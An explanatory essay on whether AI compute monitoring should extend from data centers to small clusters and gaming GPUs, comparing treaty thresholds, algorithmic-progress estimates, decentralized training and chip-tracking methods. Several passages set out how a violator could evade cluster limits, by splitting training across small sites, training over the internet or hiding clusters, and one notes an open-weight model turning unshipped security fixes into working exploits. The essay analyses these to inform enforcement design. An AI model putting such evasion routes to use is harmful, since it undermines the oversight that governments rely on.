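# Should AI compute monitoring reach consumer GPUs and small clusters, or only data centers?

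## What compute monitoring covers and where the lines are drawn

Compute monitoring means tracking the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, so that a government or an international body knows who could build a very capable system and can intervene before they do. Most plans to limit or pause advanced AI depend on it, partly because there is no better option. Anyone can copy code in seconds, and nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained, when it may be too late to impose a limit. Chips are expensive physical objects, and the ones that matter most today are in data centers.

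Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. If that continues, a limit that now covers only warehouse-sized data centers will have to fall to catch the same models, first to a few servers in an office and then perhaps to the graphics card in a gaming PC. Even people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether monitoring should extend that far.

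Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A training run's total FLOP is the hardware's speed multiplied by the time it runs, minus the operations lost while chips wait for data.

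A rule can use either measure. A threshold in training FLOP applies to the developer of a model, while one in FLOP/s applies to the owner of a machine, whatever the machine is used for. Speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia that runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A cluster, meaning a set of chips networked to work on one task, counts as 100 "H100-equivalents" if its combined speed is 100 times that of one H100.

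### An H100 beside a gaming card

Online comparisons of gaming PCs with this hardware tend to go wrong at the first step, because chips work faster on less precise numbers and manufacturers list a speed for each precision. For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity," a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion FLOP/s. For the RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the generation launched in January 2025, NVIDIA lists 209.5 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits without sparsity.

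| | H100 (SXM version) | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, without sparsity | about 990 trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | NVLink, 900 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, about 128 GB/s |
| Price | about $30,000 in 2025 | $1,999 at launch |

Compared like for like, the H100 is a little under five times as fast as the RTX 5090 and six times as fast as the older RTX 4090. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with the RTX 5090's ordinary one inflates the gap to more than ninefold. On 32-bit arithmetic outside their specialized AI circuits, the RTX 5090 is faster, at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s to the H100's 67 trillion.

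The RTX 5090's listed speed also depends on how the chip adds up the products when it multiplies 16-bit numbers. It can keep the running total in 16 bits or in 32. Developers normally train with 32-bit totals because rounding errors pile up otherwise, but the card runs at half speed in that mode. Its listed speed is therefore 419 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals or 209.5 trillion with 32-bit totals, so it counts as 0.42 or 0.21 of an H100. Under a treaty that sets limits in H100-equivalents, the choice between these figures determines how many gaming cards a person may keep.

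Raw speed also overstates how useful the gaming card is for training large models. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and those chips must exchange results continually during training. The H100's dedicated links carry about seven times as much data as the gaming card's connection. Five RTX 5090s therefore match an H100's arithmetic speed but do less useful work on a large model. The gaming card is cheaper for its speed. At launch price it cost under $10 per trillion FLOP/s, against roughly $30 for the H100. Data-center buyers spend much of their money on memory and communication, and the barrier between the two classes of hardware depends on training methods continuing to need them.

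### The case for stopping at the data center

Compute governance researchers have mostly proposed monitoring only large installations. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is that regulators can detect large-scale computing, measure it and deny people access to it, and that very few companies make the hardware. They also recommended leaving small-scale computing out of any scheme.

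A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the process requires, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory these chips use. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore, in principle, count new AI chips as they leave the factory.

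Larger sites are also easier to find. The same authors think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are estimates, and because the authors want a strict regime, their doubts about small sites are more telling than their confidence about large ones.

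The remaining reason to confine monitoring to data centers is that no one would need to check how ordinary people use their graphics cards. Millions of people own them for games, video editing or small experiments. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for verifying the training of large models, separates data-center AI chips from consumer cards such as the RTX 4090. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, likewise addresses rules on large-scale development and deployment.

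Drawing the boundary at data centers is a choice about scope, though, and sometimes an openly provisional one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international agreement, covers only data-center accelerators. It excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, and leaves it to further research whether they could also be used to violate the agreement. A government that adopted such a scheme would be assuming that dangerous training needs a large cluster. As long as that is true, the scheme would provide nearly all the safety of broader monitoring with a small fraction of the intrusion, but otherwise inspectors would miss dangerous training done outside data centers.

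### Government thresholds and campaigners' thresholds

Governments have set high thresholds for compute monitoring. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required anyone holding a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s to report its existence and location. Such a cluster is about as fast as 101,000 H100s and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

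The two best-known laws since then regulate models rather than chip ownership. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk," and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Someone with a room full of graphics cards has no duty under either law unless they use them to train a very large model.

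Campaigners propose lower thresholds, and more of them base these on the hardware itself. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring operators to have a license from 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s. Both thresholds would cover a well-funded university laboratory or a mid-sized company, but they are far above what a household would own.

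The lowest proposed lines, which have changed over time, come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit he co-founded. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quotes his demands that governments cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and "track all GPUs sold." Read literally, that last demand covers every gaming card sold, and the quoted passage makes no exception for small holdings.

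One exception by 2025 was the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which proposes making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They concede that something would be lost, but argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, while one set too high would, on their view of the danger, kill everyone. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few people.

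MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, set the allowance at 16, double the limit of eight in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, already used 16. A footnote there describes eight as clearly safe and 16 as likely still safe for some time.

In the table below, the equivalents for training runs assume H100s working at full 16-bit speed for 100 days.

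| Who drew the line | Where it falls | Equivalent hardware | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP training run | 11,700 H100s for 100 days | Report to the US government |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 FLOP/s cluster | 101,000 H100-equivalents | Report to the US government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP training run | 11,700 H100s for 100 days | Published safety plans, incident reports |
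| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP training run | 1,170 H100s for 100 days | Notification, testing, risk reduction |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 H100-equivalents | Reporting |
| ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 H100-equivalents | License |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP training run | 117 H100s for 100 days | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP training run | about one H100 for 100 days | Advance approval and monitoring |
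| Scher and colleagues | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration in a monitored facility |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | More than eight H100s per person | 8 H100-equivalents | Illegal unless monitored |

The ban at 10^24 FLOP falls below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download. MIRI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. It does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, but compares the situation to driving in fog toward a known cliff, where the driver should brake. MIRI chose the low limit because nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, and because algorithms would improve during the year or two an agreement would need to come into force.

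A reader replied that the limit is so far below anything regulators now call "frontier" that governments may reject it without considering it. That prediction seems right, but it doesn't affect whether the limit is safe. The reader also suspected that the official thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The allowance of 16 chips and the ban at 10^24 FLOP belong together. Scher and colleagues want the hardware that escapes monitoring to be too slow for a prohibited run. The check is short:

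- 16 chips × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 6.31 × 10^7 seconds
- 6.31 × 10^7 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 730 days

No real cluster runs at full speed for two years. The authors reach the same figure by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization, which halves it. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 16 bits and the same utilization, training would take four years. Switching to 8 bits does not get around the draft's formal limit, since the draft counts low-precision operations in full.

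MIRI argues that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might notice it. It also admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, so much of the protection has to come from how slow the run is. Adding chips shortens the run proportionally, so ten such clusters working together would need only 73 days. The draft forbids owners to combine or rotate small sets of chips for this purpose, but the ban can be enforced only if violators are found.

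The same 16 chips would reach the draft's other limits much sooner. They pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in about a week. The draft would also ban post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP, because the parameters of many strong models are already public and somebody could try to improve them. Sixteen unmonitored H100s reach that limit in 73 days. The two-year barrier therefore protects much less against a modified copy of an existing model than against a new model trained from scratch.

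A single RTX 5090 gaming card running at full speed would take about 18 months to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 150 years to reach 10^24. Even the strictest detailed proposal can therefore leave ordinary owners alone, as long as 10^24 remains the right threshold for the ban.

### What the draft leaves alone, and how

Under the draft, anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. People could also keep running existing models, including those they have downloaded, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop them. Owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents could leave them where they are, but anyone with a larger set would have to place it in a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep title to their chips and use them remotely. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which would cover a purchase of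 five RTX 5090s but not a purchase of one.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves out gamers because they own too few chips to reach its limit, whereas Shavit's design and *How to Catch a GPU* set consumer GPUs apart as a type of chip. Scher and colleagues don't draw a firm line between AI chips and other chips, and their definition can include hardware that was built for another purpose but works well for AI. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals 76 RTX 5090s, or 38 if officials count the faster 16-bit figure. Chips in the same place count together even if no one has networked them for AI. Read literally, the agreement could cover a large gaming café with top-end machines, though an annex would have to settle what counts as an AI chip, and its drafters would presumably deal with such cases.

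An exemption by type covers gaming cards no matter how low the threshold is set or how capable the cards become, but an exemption by quantity covers fewer cards as the threshold falls. The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the cluster limit immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limit. The commentary mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision, which is 38 RTX 5090s on the stricter count of their speed and 19 on the looser one.

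Another reader of MIRI's explanation thought this descent had a limit. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day, no authority could realistically enforce a ban. The reader concluded that a plan should be designed so that no authority ever has to enforce a ban at that level.

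## How much hardware a dangerous model would need, and why the amount falls

How long an allowance of 16 H100s stays safe depends on how fast training methods improve, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Suppose a model of some fixed ability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years the same ability takes:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

At g = 3, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take a third as much next year and about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years. Researchers disagree widely about g, and nobody knows C0.

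### How fast methods improve

The usual historical estimate of how fast the required compute falls comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It found that the compute needed to predict standard samples of text at a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on the size, training data and prediction scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted these data to an equation in which errors shrink as models and datasets grow, with an added term for the year of publication. Halving every eight months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which most people round to three.

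Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from under twofold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has since raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from his research group, Epoch AI. That guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. Ho finds the number hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

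MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach that level. This is close to what a monitoring authority wants to know, since the owner of a small cluster would be copying an ability others had already shown to be possible. The method relies on few data points, though, and can produce absurd results. Ho mentions one ability level at which it implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

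Comparisons of this kind can also reflect distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, and leave out what was used to train the larger one. For a regulator, the saving is still real as long as the larger model remains available to copy from.

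The lowest estimate, that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, comes from a direct experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data contributed more to the improvement than better model design. Patel and Han expect their runs were too small to show some of the gains.

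### From a data center to a gaming card

If an RTX 5090 does useful work 40 percent of the time, a year of training at 16 bits gives:

209.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

A 10^24 FLOP run would therefore take the card about 380 years today. At g = 3, the card could match that run in one year after methods had improved for 5.4 years, since 3^5.4 is about 380. The table repeats the calculation for other values of g and for the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, also at 40 percent use.

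| Yearly gain (g) | RTX 5090, 10^24 task | RTX 5090, 10^26 task | 16 H100s, 10^24 task | 16 H100s, 10^26 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 13 years | 23 years | 3.6 years | 14 years |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 5.4 years | 9.6 years | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI newsletter) | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 0.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 (MIRI) | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.5 years |

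Small clusters would be able to train a dangerous model years before gaming cards could. If the compute required falls threefold each year, then in about 18 months 16 H100s could train, in one year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today. A limit of 16 H100s would therefore need revising soon after an agreement took effect.

The calculation ignores memory, so it overstates what the gaming card can do. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, so the card's 32 GB holds a model of roughly two billion parameters. Developers can move part of the work into the computer's ordinary memory, but this makes training much slower. Better hardware, however, would shorten the waits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubled about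 every two years. If gaming cards kept up that pace at a constant price, the waits would fall from 5.4 and 9.6 years to 4.1 and 7.3.

The starting amount, C0, is the largest unknown, since neither 10^24 nor 10^26 FLOP comes from measuring where danger begins. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If danger begins only well above that, each tenfold increase in C0 adds about two years to the wait at g = 3, or one year at g = 10.

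### Whether the trend will reach small machines

Better methods also help the largest developers, because a given budget buys more ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the "performance effect" and distinguish it from the "access effect," by which a given ability gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then companies with large budgets had moved on to much stronger systems. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the biggest data centers, where a government can see them and prepare. The leading developers could also use their better models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

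This is a good argument for watching data centers first, but the protection is temporary. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time." In some fields, such as biotechnology, an attacker with a weaker model may still beat a defender with a stronger one. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, a bigger model that is also uncontrollable would not protect anyone. A pause would also shrink the leaders' advantage, because they would stop advancing while everyone else caught up.

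Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether small developers get the full benefit of better methods. They removed modern components from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested since the older LSTM design reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for the methods they had not tested brought the total to less than 100, whereas the rate found by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

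They attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Their results give a total gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, when extended to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

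The finding is only partly reassuring about gaming cards. A year's work on an RTX 5090 provides a fifth of the 2023 compute budget, so its owner already gets most of the Transformer's advantage. The finding casts more doubt on the projection, because the table assumes yearly gains over today's methods, and past gains over obsolete methods don't guarantee that. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with a plain Transformer. Their evidence is thin, however. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

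Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the trend may not matter. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that human-level AI needs at most as much computation as the brain, which he puts at about 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one RTX 4090. He now expects language models to fall short of human-level AI and to be replaced by a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to that of the human cortex. He guesses that this algorithm would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022 and could be trained on something like one gaming GPU. Large models that year took somewhere around 10^24 FLOP, and an RTX 5090 could perform a thousandth of that in under five months. If he is right, tens of thousands of people could build such a system, and Byrnes thinks that knowing where the giant data centers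 are would help only marginally.

Critics doubt that the brain's efficiency would carry over to a graphics card. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* replied that the brain's operations are highly sparse and that GPUs run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. Another pointed out that the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and that storing one byte for each would take the memory of more than 3,000 RTX 5090s. A third estimated the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take one card over a century but 16 H100s under two years.

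Byrnes says that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to discover, which could explain why nobody has found such an algorithm despite the money spent on AI. He also says the cortex proves that a better algorithm exists. He gives no date and no measured C0, so a regulator cannot derive a threshold from his argument. But if he is right, no threshold would work for long, even one low enough to cover gaming PCs.

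### Running a model that someone else has trained

Using a model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI calculated what fits on a top gaming card if the model's parameters are compressed to about half a byte each. After setting aside memory for the text in progress and for software, it arrived at a ceiling of about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090. It then compared the best open-weight models under the ceiling with the best models of any size and measured how far behind they were:

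| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

These lags may be longer in real use. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* supports the warning. It compared open models of all sizes and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Long documents also take up memory, which leaves room for only a smaller model.

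Epoch AI had not repeated the gaming-card study by the end of October 2026. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need a server. Between January and late May 2026, the best of them trailed closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Despite this lag, open-weight models can already do harm. In another Epoch AI test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

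Compute monitoring can prevent a dangerous model from being made, but it offers little help once someone has published one. An authority can stop a training run in progress, but it can't recall a released model, because anyone can copy it and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about three times more efficient each year, not counting gains from cheaper hardware.

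### Training over the internet

A group might also avoid a limit on cluster size by joining many small sets of chips over the internet, but sending data between them would be slow. In the simplest method, every machine holds a full copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and averages its corrections with the others after each step. For a model of 10 billion parameters at 16 bits, the corrections take up 20 GB. An H100's dedicated link could move them in about a fiftieth of a second, but a 100-megabit home connection would need 27 minutes. Sending the corrections for 100,000 steps would take the home machine about five years.

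A technique called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by having the machines train separately for a while before they merge their changes. If they synchronized every 500 steps instead of every step, five years of transfers would shrink to less than four days. However, the copies of the model diverge slightly between merges, and in the basic version each machine still needs enough memory to train the whole model. A gaming card doesn't have enough for a model of 10 billion parameters. The researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible. The article describes a network of small data centers as more plausible.

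Developers have already trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on H100s in several countries. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* also lists an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research and Consilience 40B from Nous Research. It estimates that even the largest of these runs used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4.

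Training runs over the internet are about a thousandfold smaller than frontier runs, and Epoch AI notes that many monitoring proposals depend on that gap lasting. But internet runs are only a factor of two below the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed ban. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If internet runs grew at the same rate, they would stay a thousandfold behind the frontier and still pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years.

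*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that several large companies already split training across multiple data centers because the biggest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, more than many single locations can supply. Those sites are still large, and dedicated fiber often connects them. Inspectors would face a different problem with someone evading a limit, who would more likely use a handful of rented server rooms, each too small to register.

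### What builds up during a pause

Critics of a pause argue that it could make the eventual danger worse. While large training runs are banned, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods, so unused capability builds up, which is called a hardware overhang. Whoever trains first after the pause, or cheats during it, could make a sudden leap. With g = 3, three years of better methods would make the same hardware 27 times as effective. If the hardware available for one run also kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow 125-fold in that time, and the next run could have more than 3,000 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. Better methods alone would cut the price of a million-dollar run to about $4,000 in five years, which matters more for small clusters.

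Supporters of a pause can reply that chips could still be monitored while it lasts. If inspectors count new AI chips at the factory and make sure they stay in declared facilities, the stock may grow, but nobody can use it for a prohibited run without being noticed. Governments could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ends, so that developers could not use the whole stock at once. Neither measure works if the agreement collapses, which is the scenario the critics have in mind.

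Methods are harder to contain, but a cap on compute would probably slow their progress. Some people expect the opposite, that a cap would push laboratories toward efficiency and so bring the danger closer. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the most valuable improvements help only in large runs, researchers who cannot make large runs will have trouble finding them. Ho's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Better data and distillation depend less on huge experiments, so progress on them could continue. MIRI would go further than a cap and restrict the research itself.

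Even a slower trend increases the number of people who could break the rules. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more developers train dangerous models, and that even strict global oversight of compute might not stop them all. Gaming cards make this harder because a pause confined to data centers would not restrict their sales. Each year of the pause, more cards would be in private hands, and better methods would let each card do more.

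## What it would take to find and control smaller holdings

To cover smaller machines, an authority would have to find them or track them from the factory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory split enforcement into three jobs: making sure monitored chips follow the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They argue that as the permitted cluster shrinks, watching known chips still works but gets more expensive because there are more sites. Finding undeclared chips gets so much harder that they expect this job to fail first.

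### What shows from outside

Cooling equipment is the main sign that a building holds a cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but removing the heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual in a satellite image.

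A site a tenth that size can use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover anything smaller. Of the last two rows in the table, one applies their figure of about one kilowatt per H100 to the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, and the other adds a single gaming PC.

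| Holding | Power draw | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | The same chillers as a hotel or hospital |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 H100s | about 16 kW | A load like two home car chargers |
| One PC with an RTX 5090 | under 1 kW | Nothing |

Electricity records have the same problem. Data centers draw unusually steady power day and night, but a 100-kilowatt customer is one of millions of mid-sized businesses. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would therefore give inspectors many more legitimate data centers to rule out, in addition to all the buildings that only resemble data centers.

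The 10,000-chip figure rests largely on one open-source image classifier. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their analysis leaves out gaming PCs, which offer even less for an observer to detect than the smallest site it covers.

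### Following chips from the factory

Company records account for more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large sites it had located held only 15 percent of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, that would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

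MIRI doubts that its own 16-chip limit can be monitored reliably, and it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its thresholds. Its plan depends on tracking new chips from the factory to a declared facility. If that works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, and the stock outside the system cannot grow. This approach can still work under a lower limit, because the factory records every chip regardless of the size of the order. But a lower limit makes small leaks matter more, since a few missing crates that would be trivial under a limit of 10,000 chips are serious under a limit of 16.

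Under the draft's original limit on each site's speed, it was still feasible to break the ban on combining small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit on memory. Owners would have to register any cluster whose chips hold more than 1,280 GB in total, the memory of 16 H100s, even if it is slower than 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters.

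MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a violator to use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes. MIRI adds that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would probably report it. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale run. But if better methods reduce the size of the run that an authority needs to prevent, a violator would need fewer sites, and fewer people would be in a position to report it.

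The memory limit also affects gaming hardware. Forty RTX 5090s hold 1,280 GB in total, so the new definition cuts the old allowance of up to 76 cards almost in half. It still doesn't cover anyone with ten cards or fewer.

Tracking gaming cards individually would be a much bigger job. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics industry, put 2024 shipments of desktop graphics cards at about 34.7 million, not counting the chips in laptops. That is more than all the AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which were made over several years. Most of these cards are far weaker than an RTX 5090, so a registry could ignore them at first. But the top cards are also sold through shops to private buyers, who resell them, give them away or store them unused, while a registry of data-center chips mostly has to track companies.

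### Controls built into the chip

An authority could require chips to report their location, or to work only with permission, instead of searching for them. Engineers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and note that some may need only a change to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

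Location verification works by timing a reply. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t puts an upper limit on the distance d:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second, so if a server gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server, or about 400 if the signal went through optical fiber. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles around them overlap.

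Location verification can usually show which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would help catch smugglers, but it would not show whether 20 gaming cards in the same city are in 20 homes or one basement.

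Offline licensing controls a chip's use rather than its location. A license might cover a number of operations or a period of time, and when it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another. The licensing authority signs each license cryptographically, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the license. The owner can load the license by hand, so the chip never has to go online.

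With remote shutdown, the chip runs normally until it receives a signed command to stop. This is less trouble for an honest owner than a license that expires unless renewed, but it is weaker because a chip that never receives the command keeps running.

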